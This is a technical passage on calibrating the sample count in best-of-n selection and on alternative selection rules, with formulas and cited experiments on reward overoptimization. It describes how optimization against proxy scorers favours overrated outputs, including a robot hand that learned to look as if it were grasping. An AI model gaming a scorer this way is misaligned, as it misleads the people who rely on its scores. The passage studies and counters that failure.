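Best-of-n is simpler to run than a quantilizer, and the operator only has to choose the sample count, n. If n is too low, the software rarely draws a good candidate, and if it is too high, the software tends to select candidates that the scorer overrates. The best value depends on the scorer, the reference policy and the kind of prompt, so the operator has to measure it.

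### The measured rise and fall

The best-known evidence that true quality rises and then falls comes from 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues. Human ratings at hundreds of settings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and defined true quality as this "gold" model's score. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and used the labels to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 generated candidate answers, a proxy model selected one, and the gold model scored it.

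As n rose, the gold score climbed and then fell. For each proxy model, the curve fitted

gain = d(α − βd),

where the gain is the gold score above the reference policy's average, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to that proxy model. The gain is largest at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β, and it returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then ran a test up to n = 60,000 and found that it still held.

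Suppose a scorer's peak is at d = 1.5. That is a KL divergence of 2.25 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 25. The gain returns to zero at 9 nats, or about n = 22,000. Best-of-4 already achieves 78 percent of the peak gain, and best-of-100 still has 93 percent. On a curve like this, an operator who is unsure where the peak lies gives up little by choosing a smaller n. (Other curves fall much faster, as an example below shows.)

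Larger proxy models reached higher peak gold scores, and both constants changed smoothly with the number of parameters, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for a proxy model of a given size. More training data also helped, but proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The size of the reference model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter reference model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence that n can stay the same when the reference model grows.

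These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. For the single riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the winning answer was "A sponge" at n = 10 (gold score 0.48) and a sentence about tornadoes at n = 100 (−0.34). At n = 30,000 it was a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The gold model's scores can therefore be wrong too, and the experiment can't measure any loss these errors cause.

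### How scorer error and coverage determine the best n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a bound that accounts for the rise and fall. They compare best-of-n with a better policy that the operator would like to match, and call the shortfall in true quality the regret. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error on ordinary reference outputs, and let scores and quality both run from 0 to R. Let C be one plus the chi-squared divergence of the better policy from the reference, so a large C means poor coverage. Once n is large enough for the coverage, the regret is, up to constant factors, at most

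R · C · log(R/ε) / n + √(n · ε²).

The term that shrinks as 1/n is the loss from searching too little, since more draws make it likelier that one is as good as the better policy's output. The term that grows as √n is the loss from the scorer's errors. It grows at this rate because the average size of the error on selected outputs is at most ε times the square root of one plus the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n, and that divergence is roughly n/2.

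Balancing the two costs gives a best n proportional to

(R · C · log(R/ε) / ε)^(2/3).

Ignoring the logarithm, the best n becomes about 1.6 times larger when ε is halved and about 4.6 times larger when C is ten times larger. The regret at the best n shrinks only as ε^(2/3), so halving the regret requires a scorer whose ε is 2.8 times smaller. The bound leaves its constants unspecified and covers the worst case, so an operator can use it to decide whether to raise or lower n after a change, but not to choose the initial n.

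Huang and colleagues also show that the worst case can happen. For some combinations of model and scorer, regret grows as √n, and for some, no choice of n brings it below the order of ε^(2/3). The lowest regret any method can guarantee is proportional to ε, and they designed another selection rule that achieves it. Sriraman and Block note that best-of-n is also open to reward hacking when performance is measured by win-rate.

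Best-of-n does better on tasks with a right answer. If 20 percent of reference outputs are correct, a policy that returned only those would make each of them five times as likely, and no output's probability would rise by more than that factor. The loss from drawing too few samples then shrinks as e^(−n/5), and the best n is proportional to 5 · log(1/ε). With a scorer that misjudges 1 percent of outputs, ε is 0.1 and the formula gives about 12, again up to a constant. Twelve draws contain at least one correct answer 93 percent of the time.

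Huang and colleagues drew 20,000 answers per prompt and worked out how best-of-8,192 would change accuracy. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to unselected answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model.

| Scorer | Parameters | Grade-school math (GSM8K) | Math and chemistry questions (MMLU) | Advanced math (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
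| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The same n that hurt results on grade-school math with the weakest scorer worked well with the other three. The loss on MMLU is uncertain because those figures have margins of error of about 6 points. When scorers differ in their training, size doesn't reliably predict which will work better. The 3-billion-parameter scorer clearly beat the 7-billion-parameter one on advanced math.

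### Calibrating n with trusted scores

Khalaf and colleagues turn the search for the peak into a procedure they call HedgeTune. It needs trusted scores for a sample of outputs, which can come from people or from a stronger model that is too slow or expensive for everyday use. The operator does this once for each combination of reference and scorer:

1. Draw outputs from the reference policy and give each one a proxy score and a trusted score.
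2. Convert each proxy score to its proxy quantile, u.
3. Estimate Q(u), the average trusted score of outputs at quantile u.
4. Find the n at which expected true quality stops rising.

The expected true quality of best-of-n is the average of Q over the winner's quantile,

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du.

If n could vary continuously, the peak would be where the derivative is zero, which means

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

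The software solves this numerically and rounds n to the nearest whole number. The factor 1 + n log u changes sign at u = e^(−1/n), which is the 78th percentile for n = 4 and the 98th for n = 64. Raising n moves probability from outputs below that point to outputs above it. At the peak, the quality gained above that point offsets the quality lost below it.

Suppose true quality equals u up to the 95th percentile and is zero above it, so that the scorer is right about 95 percent of outputs and completely wrong about its favorites. The integral then gives

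V(n) = n/(n + 1) · 0.95^(n+1).

| n | Average proxy quantile | Winners from the worthless top 5 percent | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.451 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 10% | 0.572 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.619 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 34% | 0.560 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 96% | 0.035 |

For this curve, the derivative condition reduces to n(n + 1) = 19.5, which gives n = 3.94, or 4 after rounding. By n = 16, the operator would do better without selection.

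A quantilizer does better on the same curve. Its average true quality is 1 − q/2 − 0.04875/q, which reaches 0.688 at q = 0.31. Best-of-4 makes the worthless outputs at the very top nearly four times as likely, its largest increase for any outputs, while the quantilizer makes everything in the top 31 percent 3.2 times as likely. An operator who can draw 16 samples could return one of the best five at random and average 0.668, compared with 0.39 for best-of-16. If calibration shows a bad band at the very top, changing the selection rule may help more than lowering n.

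With a small pool of ratings, the operator can skip the curve and count. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the exact formula. Rank K rated outputs to the same prompt from lowest to highest proxy score. If the software draws n of them without replacement, the chance that the j-th wins is

C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose six plans, in order of rising proxy score, have true quality 40, 55, 60, 70, 75 and 30. Best-of-1 then averages 55, best-of-2 averages 55.7 and best-of-3 averages 51. One set of ratings thus gives an estimate for every n up to the size of the pool, and the operator can average the estimates over many prompts.

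### How many peaks there can be

Khalaf and colleagues prove that true quality has at most one turning point if the selection method meets two conditions. First, for any two settings, the ratio of the stronger setting's probabilities to the weaker setting's must rise steadily with the proxy score. Second, the rate at which the log of an output's probability grows with the setting must be continuous and rise with the score. Best-of-n meets both conditions. The ratio between n = 8 and n = 4, for example, is 2u⁴, which rises with the score. True quality only has to be bounded and never negative. It can then rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

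The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose true quality is 1 for the lower half of outputs and for those between quantiles 0.99 and 0.999, and 0 for all the others. Best-of-n then averages

0.5^n + 0.999^n − 0.99^n,

which falls from 0.51 at n = 1 to 0.07 at n = 6, climbs to 0.70 near n = 255 and then sinks toward zero. That is two turning points. The error is in the proof, which takes a rule about fixed functions and applies it to a function that changes with n.

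Gui and colleagues prove that V, the curve of quality against n, has no more turning points than Q, the curve of quality against proxy quantile. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, so does V, and the operator can raise n until one more candidate no longer improves quality. If Q turns more than once, this rule can stop at a minor peak, or at n = 1 as in the example above. It is then safer to compute V for every n that the ratings support and choose the n with the highest V.

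### What calibration has found so far

In their controlled experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and reversed the scorer's ranking within the top 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent. HedgeTune found the peak each time. With only the top 5 percent reversed, a tuned form of soft selection beat best-of-n by about 10 percent from around n = 50 onward. The experiment confirms that HedgeTune can find a peak the experimenters built in, given a very large number of trusted scores.

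Their more realistic experiment covered 32 training runs for small proxy models. Each run used between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and in half of the runs 25 percent of the labels were noise. Each proxy model then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With some proxy models, true quality rose and then fell as n increased, more visibly when the labels were noisy or the training data scarce. With others, it fell as soon as a second candidate was added, so the best setting was n = 1. In a few cases, it fell or stayed flat at low and middle values of n and then jumped at high ones, which nobody has explained. The proxy models had only 44 million parameters, so these failures are probably more common than they would be with a current model.

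Gui and colleagues tested 13 larger reward models on public sets of 32 answers per prompt, across five tasks where software can check the answers. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the top eighth of answers by score was better than average. The six exceptions were all in code generation. One of these six models, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at n = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. Three others, including the very large Nemotron-340B, lowered correctness as soon as n exceeded 1, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points.

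They then chose a cap on n using half of the data and tested it on the other half. The cap gained 9.2 points over best-of-32 in the six bad combinations and 0.9 points across all 65, so most of these scorers needed no cap at or below 32. A scorer's ordinary accuracy at ranking pairs of answers predicted the bad combinations about as well as the check of the top eighth, so it is a sensible first test. The spread of the scores predicted them poorly because it doesn't measure whether the high-scoring answers are good.

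When several values of n perform about equally well, an operator can choose among them based on running time and caution about the scorer. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports success rates on four robot tasks with 2 to 32 candidate actions per step. On average, 32 candidates did best, but only marginally better than 8 or 16. Compared with a single candidate, a step took 3.5 times as long with 32 candidates and 1.5 times as long with 8. The researchers adopted 32. An operator with doubts about the scorer would have good reason to choose 8, which gives nearly the same success rate with a quarter of the ratio cap.

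### Too few ratings at the top

In best-of-64, 47 percent of the selected outputs come from the top 1 percent by score, but if people rate 200 outputs at random, only about two come from that band. In the example with the worthless top 5 percent, a random sample of 20 outputs misses the bad band entirely 36 percent of the time. The operator then sees quality rise with score across the whole sample and concludes that a larger n is always better. Typical warning signs are a best n at the end of the tested range and a best n that changes substantially when the operator drops a random tenth of the ratings and recalculates.

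The damage from an undetected band depends on n. Gui and colleagues show that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of outputs can change average quality by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n of its range. For a flaw in the top 0.1 percent, that limit is 0.8 percent of the range with best-of-8 and 63 percent with best-of-1,000. For the same reason, we can't use a pool of ratings to show that an n larger than the pool is safe. In one of their simulations, where the errors had a tail only slightly heavier than a bell curve's, true quality was still rising at n = 512, although it provably falls back to the reference average eventually.

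The remedy is to concentrate the ratings on the high-scoring outputs that best-of-n tends to select. An operator could score 10,000 outputs automatically, then have people rate 50 from the top 1 percent, 50 from the next 9 percent and 50 from the rest, weighting each group's ratings by its share of all outputs. The top 1 percent would then get 50 ratings, whereas a random sample of 150 outputs would include only one or two of them.

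### Judges that share the scorer's mistakes

Calibration can only find errors that the trusted judge recognizes. In the same example, suppose the judge makes the scorer's mistake on half of the worthless outputs. Calibration then gives n = 6 instead of 4, and true quality drops only from 0.619 to 0.599. If the judge makes the mistake on four out of five, calibration gives n = 13, and true quality is 0.453, no better than an unselected draw.

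This is a real danger when the scorer and the judge are both language models, because they may have learned from similar data. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to human raters. They add that people can also prefer an output that only appears to do what they want. For example, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

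With a judge like this, the trusted score keeps climbing alongside the proxy score even at very large n. To check whether the outputs are actually improving, the operator can mix unlabeled winners from n = 1 and the planned n, and have people compare them using better evidence than either model had. For the web shop, people would install the plans on a test server and check whether the prices are right.

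### Prompts with different peaks

A single n for all prompts can do well on average and badly on some of them. Suppose the outputs that the scorer ranks in its top 5 percent are worthless on half of the prompts, and the scorer is exact on the other half. Average quality peaks at n = 6. At n = 64 the average is 0.51, still above the 0.48 of unselected outputs, but quality on the faulty half has fallen to 0.035.

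The robot experiments in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* show this pattern. The researchers added three kinds of error to the physics simulator that scored the candidates. Across all 60 tasks and all three errors, safe completion rose from 43.8 percent with one candidate to 47.0 percent with 75. On the hardest tasks near people, with a simulator that exaggerated the arm's response, safe completion fell from 82 percent with 30 candidates to 70 percent with 75. In one handover task with a different error, completion fell from 50 percent with five candidates to 10 percent with 75. The researchers chose these two cases because they show the effect, and the handover figures rest on ten runs each.

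A safety filter that discarded every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe didn't solve the problem, because the software still chose unsafe actions that the simulator had missed. With position errors in the simulator, the number of these choices rose from 95 to 161 as the number of candidates increased from five to 75.

Averaging can also produce several peaks. Gui and colleagues note that this can happen when easy prompts peak early and hard ones late, and they recommend a separate curve for each group. A natural way to group prompts is by task, such as code, arithmetic and open-ended writing. Code should be calibrated separately, given where the failures were in their data. For a prompt that fits no group, the lowest calibrated sample count is the cautious choice.

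### Changes after calibration

n is calibrated for one reference policy and one scorer, so updating either can change the best value. Suppose a new version of the model has learned to write answers that the scorer overrates, and the worthless band grows from the top 5 percent to the top 15 percent. The best n is now 2, and the old setting of 4 gives a true quality of 0.355, slightly below the 0.361 of an unselected draw.

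Even a change in the format of the reward model's input can make correctness fall at large n. Gui and colleagues had the Tulu-3 8B reward model score 256 answers to each of 500 math problems. When the model received both the question and the answer, correctness peaked at n = 64 and did not clearly fall afterward. When it received only the answer, correctness peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower by n = 256. A third version masked the question but kept the usual conversation layout, and correctness again showed no clear fall, so the layout seems to have been part of the cause.

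If the scorer changes, the operator can keep the old outputs and trusted ratings, rescore the outputs and recalculate n, which takes almost no extra work. If the reference policy changes, the old outputs no longer represent what the model writes, so calibration needs new outputs and new ratings. Users' prompts can also shift between updates, so people can rate a few winners each week alongside unselected answers to the same prompts. If the winners' lead in these ratings shrinks, the operator should recalibrate.

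### Letting n vary by prompt

Some prompts get a good answer on the first draw and others need dozens, so a fixed n wastes computation. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) divides a fixed total of draws among a batch of prompts in two stages. It first draws a few candidates for every prompt to estimate the distribution of that prompt's proxy scores. It then assigns the remaining draws one at a time, each to the prompt where one more candidate should raise the top score the most. The draws within each stage can run in parallel, so the method adds only one extra round of waiting.

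In an illustration by Raman and colleagues, one prompt succeeds on 95 percent of draws and another on 5 percent. With 25 draws each, the expected number of prompts with at least one success is 1.72. If each prompt instead gets ten draws and the other 30 go to whichever has not yet succeeded, that number rises to 1.87. They tested the method on 12 combinations of model and scorer, with 50 batches of prompts. It consistently beat an equal split of the same number of draws and was competitive with equal splits that had 20 percent more.

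All of these comparisons use proxy scores, and here adaptive methods carry a risk that a fixed n does not. A prompt can look promising because the scorer is noisy on it. Take two prompts whose outputs vary equally in true quality, with a standard deviation of 1, and 40 draws to divide. The scorer is exact on prompt A. On prompt B it adds independent bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 3, so B's scores are spread 3.2 times as widely. Adding draws by expected gain in proxy score produces this split:

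| Split of 40 draws | Total gain in proxy score | Total gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Equal: 20 for A, 20 for B | 7.8 | 2.46 |
| By proxy gain: 11 for A, 29 for B | 8.0 | 2.23 |
| By true gain: 29 for A, 11 for B | 7.0 | 2.53 |

The adaptive rule gives extra draws to the prompt where the scorer is least reliable, and true quality ends up lower than with an equal split. If the scorer's errors on prompt B had a heavier tail, the rule could also raise n past the point where true quality peaks.

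Recent work still treats the choice of n mostly as a matter of computation. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a larger n raises the expected reward but requires more computation to generate the samples. It defines a reward model as a function that assigns higher values to preferable responses. Overoptimization cannot occur under that definition, so computation is the only reason to limit n.

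Adaptive counts also loosen the ratio cap. Suppose a batch has ten prompts with an average of 20 draws each, and the software uses five draws per prompt to explore. In the extreme case, one prompt receives all 150 remaining draws, for a total of 155. Selection could then multiply the probability of any of that prompt's outputs by up to 155, compared with 20 under an equal split.

An operator can keep most of the savings by capping the adaptive rule at a maximum n calibrated for each kind of prompt. Sampling then still stops early on easy prompts, and it can't exceed the cap on prompts with suspiciously spread-out scores. Before turning on the adaptive rule, the operator should use trusted scores to compare it with splitting the same total number of samples equally across prompts.

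## Selection rules that let the sample count grow safely

In plain best-of-n, n determines both the amount of computation and the optimization pressure. If calibration puts the peak at n = 8, an operator with enough compute for 1,000 candidates has no good use for the other 992. Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness of best-of-n to this double role. Several other selection rules control pressure with a separate setting, so drawing more candidates only brings the outputs closer to a fixed target distribution.

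The simplest such rule is the sampled quantilizer, which draws n candidates and returns one at random from the n/M with the highest scores. Its ratio cap is about M for any n. Sriraman and Block prove that its shortfall in win rate is at most, up to constant factors, M·ε + 1/n plus a term for the good outputs that the rule can't reach under a cap of M. Here ε measures how often the scorer is wrong about which of two ordinary outputs is better. Since n appears only in 1/n, raising it cannot weaken the guarantee. The operator still has to tune M, and they expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where n doesn't need to grow.

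### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and returns one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ·score). At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, so the output is an ordinary draw from the reference policy. As λ rises, the rule approaches best-of-n. (In the earlier formula e^(score/λ), a smaller λ meant more pressure. Here a larger one does.)

If λ stays fixed while n grows, the outputs approach the exponentially weighted reference distribution, which has the highest average proxy score for its KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that for scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of this ideal distribution from the rule's actual outputs is at most

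sinh²(λ/2) / n, where sinh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2.

With λ = 2 and n = 100, the bound is 0.014 nats, but the true divergence can be far smaller. For two equally likely outputs that score 0 and 1, it is about 0.00001 nats. The paper argues that 1/n is the best possible rate, but in this example ten times as many candidates cut the divergence about a hundredfold. At high λ, a small bound requires very large samples. Reducing it to 0.01 nats takes 138 candidates at λ = 2 and about 550,000 at λ = 10.

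The paper's formula for the output distribution also implies a ratio cap. An output is most favored when it scores 1 and every other candidate scores 0, which gives a cap of

n·e^λ / (e^λ + n − 1).

This is never more than n or e^λ, whichever is smaller.

| λ | Cap at n = 10 | Cap at n = 100 | Cap at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 60 | 146 |
| 10 | 10 | 99.6 | 6,880 |

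At λ = 10, the cap is almost the same as for best-of-n until n reaches the thousands. A fixed λ therefore makes it safe to raise n only if the operator would accept a cap of e^λ.

The pressure also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ, and if the scores have no upper limit, only n limits the pressure. Converting scores to proxy quantiles solves both problems. Khalaf and colleagues show that, with quantile scores, the best λ is the one at which true quality and proxy quantile have zero covariance among the selected outputs. While the covariance is positive, a higher λ still improves quality. If the covariance is already negative at λ = 0, the best λ is zero.

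### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues also propose a rule that reaches nearly the same exponentially weighted distribution with one setting, μ. For each decision, Best-of-Poisson draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with average μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. Adding one ensures there is always a candidate to return.

The winner's density at proxy quantile u is the best-of-n density, n·u^(n−1), averaged over the random n:

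(μu + 1) · e^(μ(u−1)).

The ratio is highest at u = 1, where it equals μ + 1, so its cap is the average number of candidates. With μ = 9, about 7 percent of decisions use 15 or more candidates, but the cap across decisions is still 10.

Khalaf and colleagues compared Best-of-Poisson with the exponentially weighted distribution that has the same average quantile. The two distributions' KL divergences from the reference differ by less than 0.007 nats at every μ. Plain best-of-n is also close, with a gap of about 0.02 nats at n = 2 and 0.005 at n = 10. More usefully, μ can take any positive value, so an operator can set an average of 1.5 candidates when best-of-2 optimizes too strongly. Raising μ increases both computation and optimization pressure, so Best-of-Poisson does not separate the two.

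### InferenceTimePessimism, step by step

Earlier sections mentioned that the best rule for a chi-squared budget weights each output by how far its score exceeds a threshold, and that Huang and colleagues designed a rule with the lowest regret any method can guarantee. InferenceTimePessimism is that rule, and it samples from these weights without retraining the model. Its setting, β, is the price of divergence. The target distribution has the highest possible value of the average score minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence. (Huang and colleagues put the one half inside their definition of chi-squared.)

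The reference produces the four checkout plans equally often, and the judge scores them 40, 54, 66 and 80 out of 100. In this example, β = 20.

1. The software draws n plans and scores them.
2. It finds the threshold at which the average excess score, counting lower scores as zero, equals β. It first tries the average score minus β, which is 60 − 20 = 40. No plan scores below 40, so this is the threshold. If some plans had, the software would have dropped the lowest score and recalculated, repeating this as needed.
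3. Each plan's weight is its excess over the threshold divided by β. Plans A, B, C and D get 0, 0.7, 1.3 and 2.
4. The largest weight any plan could have is (100 − 40)/20 = 3. The software draws fresh plans one at a time and accepts each with probability equal to its weight divided by 3. It accepts plan D two times out of three and plan A never.
5. It returns the first plan it accepts. If it accepts none of n plans, it returns one more ordinary draw.

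On average the software accepts one plan in three, so step 4 takes about three draws. It returns plan B 17.5 percent of the time, plan C 32.5 percent and plan D 50 percent.

| β | Threshold | Largest ratio | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 1.5 | 65 | 61.9 |
| 20 | 40 | 2 | 71 | 63.8 |
| 10 | 53.3 | 2.7 | 75 | 62.3 |
| 3.5 | 66 | 4 | 80 | 52 |

The best row is slightly better than best-of-2, which averages 63. When β is 3.5 or lower, the rule always returns the overrated plan D, so a badly chosen β can do as much harm as a badly chosen n.

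The threshold is never lower than the average score minus β. If R is the highest possible score, the ratio cap is therefore at most 1 + (R − average score)/β, apart from error in estimating the threshold from a sample. In the example, it is 3.

### Why more candidates don't break the guarantee

With ε for the scorer's error and C for coverage, as in the regret bound for best-of-n, the regret once n is large enough is at most, up to constant factors,

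√C · ε + β·C + ε²/β.

The β·C term is the loss from staying close to the reference, and ε²/β is the loss from scorer errors that selection magnifies. Setting β = ε/√C balances them. With ε = 0.1, C = 4 and scores between 0 and 1, the best β is 0.05 and each term is 0.2.

The bound doesn't depend on n. In best-of-n the largest ratio grows with n, but here β fixes it, so extra candidates only make the threshold more accurate and acceptance more likely. If quality starts above the bound, it can still fall as n rises, but not below the bound.

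The number of candidates needed is about R/β times a logarithm. A KL penalty replaces the linear weights with e^(score/β), so the largest ratio can reach e^(R/β). Accepting outputs in proportion to those weights may take a similar number of draws. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, R/β is 20 and e^(R/β) is about 485 million. This worst case arises when nearly all outputs score low and a few score very high. If the scores are spread evenly, the largest ratio is only about 20 with the exponential weights too. Also, in some cases no β gives the KL version the regret guarantee above.

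### One faulty scorer, five rules

The table gives the best setting of each rule for the scorer from an earlier example, which ranked 95 percent of outputs correctly but put worthless ones in the top 5 percent. Scores are proxy quantiles, and candidates are unlimited where the rule allows it.

| Rule | Best setting | Largest ratio | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n | λ = 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.590 |
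| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.596 |
| Best-of-n | n = 4 | 4 | 0.619 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β = 0.125 | 4 | 0.648 |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.31 | 3.2 | 0.688 |

The rules that add the most weight to the highest-scoring candidates do worst, because this scorer fails there. The exponential rules would have the advantage if the scorer were most reliable there. Even the lowest figure is far above the 0.035 that best-of-64 gets, so for an operator who wants to draw many candidates, having a separate limit matters more than which limit it is.

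### Tests with 8,192 candidates

Huang and colleagues compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-n at n = 8,192 on the three benchmarks from the previous section. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy for InferenceTimePessimism relative to unselected answers from Phi-3-Mini, with the change for best-of-8,192 in parentheses.

| Scorer | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +0.9 (−5.6) | −0.7 (−5.6) | +3.4 (+3.3) |
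| Gemma-RM | +5.6 (+4.1) | +14.3 (+7.6) | +18.4 (+15.4) |
| Llama-RM | +12.0 (+12.1) | +24.5 (+25.4) | +41.5 (+41.7) |
| Armo-RM | +12.4 (+13.1) | +21.1 (+16.2) | +26.7 (+21.7) |

InferenceTimePessimism did better in eight of the 12 cases, but the margins of error overlap in all but one, GSM8K with OASST, the weakest scorer. There it turned a loss of 5.6 percent into a gain of 0.9 percent. That gain over unselected answers is within the margin of error, so the rule prevented harm but got little benefit from the scorer.

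The comparison also favors the new rule because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for each case but left n at 8,192. Sriraman and Block observe that when n is tuned too, best-of-n mostly does better, either on accuracy or on the number of samples it needs. Adam Block co-wrote both papers. Sriraman and Block also construct cases where InferenceTimePessimism has a much lower win rate than a quantilizer, whatever the value of β.

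Huang and colleagues suggest that the differences were small because every answer in these tests was either right or wrong. Their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal in that setting. They expect a larger advantage where quality has many levels, for example in grading the steps of a proof.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports a similar comparison with up to 1,024 candidates. Accuracy under best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically rose and then fell. InferenceTimePessimism avoided the fall but stopped improving early, so a fixed β loses some of the gain when the scorer is good.

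### Adjusting the rule to each prompt

Whether more candidates help depends on whether the highest-scoring outputs tend to be correct. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the top scores of correct and incorrect answers. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, incorrect answers can dominate at large n despite a lower average, provided their scores vary enough. Suppose correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, incorrect ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the two are equally common. Then incorrect answers are in the majority above any cutoff higher than 3. If correct answers have the heavier tail, more candidates keep helping and plain best-of-n needs no limit on n. The paper also proposes a criterion for estimating when further sampling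 may become harmful.

Hsu and colleagues adjust the selection rule to the tail for each prompt. Their weights are

(1 + (α − 1) · λ · score)^(1/(α − 1)),

which are close to the exponential weights of soft best-of-n when α is near 1 and linear in the score at α = 2. For scores between 0 and 1 and λ = 4, the ratio cap is 55 in the exponential case, 9 at α = 1.5 and 5 at α = 2. The software looks at roughly the top √n scores and moves α toward 2 when many of them crowd close to the maximum. (Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail, although the term usually refers to rare, enormous scores.) In their tests the adaptive rule reached higher accuracy than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the decline of best-of-n.

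The estimate of the tail is noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates, and scores that form several clusters can distort it. It also uses only proxy scores, so the software sets the same α for an accurate scorer and an unreliable one if their scores have the same spread.

### Rewarding similarity to other candidates

Another approach is to favor typical outputs directly. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, return the candidate with the highest value of

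score + β · (average similarity to all n candidates).

The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vector representations. At β = 0 the rule is best-of-n, and with a very large β it ignores the score and returns the most central candidate. The similarity term corresponds to a Wasserstein distance, the least total effort needed to turn one distribution into another when moving probability between dissimilar texts takes more effort.

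Jinnai and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which mostly failed to improve on best-of-n. KL divergence treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as entirely different outputs. It is also hard to estimate from a few samples. The KL values they computed for 128 answers to a single question about Broadway actors ranged from 627 to 5,870.

The experiments used up to 128 candidates and three weak scorers, whose rankings correlated at only 0.32 to 0.40 with those of Eurus, the stronger reward model that stood in for true quality. The similarity rule beat best-of-n in most settings. The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the scorer and the data, but about ten prompts with trusted scores were enough to find a good value. Eurus scores were used both to tune β and to grade the main results, so the measured gain may partly reflect Eurus's biases.

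Comparing every pair of candidates takes computation that grows with n², which Jinnai and colleagues list as a limitation. With cosine similarity, comparing each candidate with the average of all the vectors, each scaled to length one, gives the same result with computation that grows only in proportion to n.

This rule has no ratio cap below n. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the rule selects any output that outscores all the others by more than 2β, no matter how unusual it is. If the scorer occasionally gives enormous scores, a large enough sample will contain such an output. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee similar effects, since a plan that skips one safety check can read almost exactly like one that includes it.

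### Majority voting

For questions with short answers, the software can count how often each answer appears and return the most common one. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) notes that this method, also called self-consistency, is widely used. The method needs no scorer, so there is no proxy score to overoptimize.

Voting makes rare outputs much less likely. If the most common answer under the reference policy has probability p, its chance of winning the vote approaches 1 as n grows, an increase by a factor of 1/p, and every other answer's chance approaches 0. This is harmful when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 30 percent of the time, one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, and scattered other answers otherwise. A single draw is correct 30 percent of the time, a vote among 100 draws only about 11 percent, and a vote among 1,000 almost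 never.

Weighting the votes by score doesn't always fix this. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove in *Best-of-Majority* that weighted voting can still have constant regret at large n, even with a perfect scorer. For example, if a half-right answer worth 0.5 gets 90 percent of the draws and the right answer, worth 1, gets 10 percent, the half-right answer wins 0.45 to 0.10.

Their alternative first discards every answer whose share of the draws is below a cutoff, then returns the highest-scoring answer left. In the 90–10 example with a cutoff of 5 percent, both answers survive and the right one is returned because it scores higher. With many draws, any surviving answer has a reference probability of about 5 percent or more, so the ratio cap is about 20. Di and colleagues prove that the method's performance does not degrade as n grows, and on math problems it outperformed both voting and best-of-n.

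*Majority of the Bests* reverses the order. The software draws n candidates, resamples many small sets of m candidates from them, finds the highest-scoring answer in each set, and returns the answer that wins most often. The size m controls how much the scorer affects the result, and n can grow while m stays fixed. All of these methods need answers that repeat, so they don't work directly for essays or long plans.

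### Caution: a penalty for unfamiliar outputs

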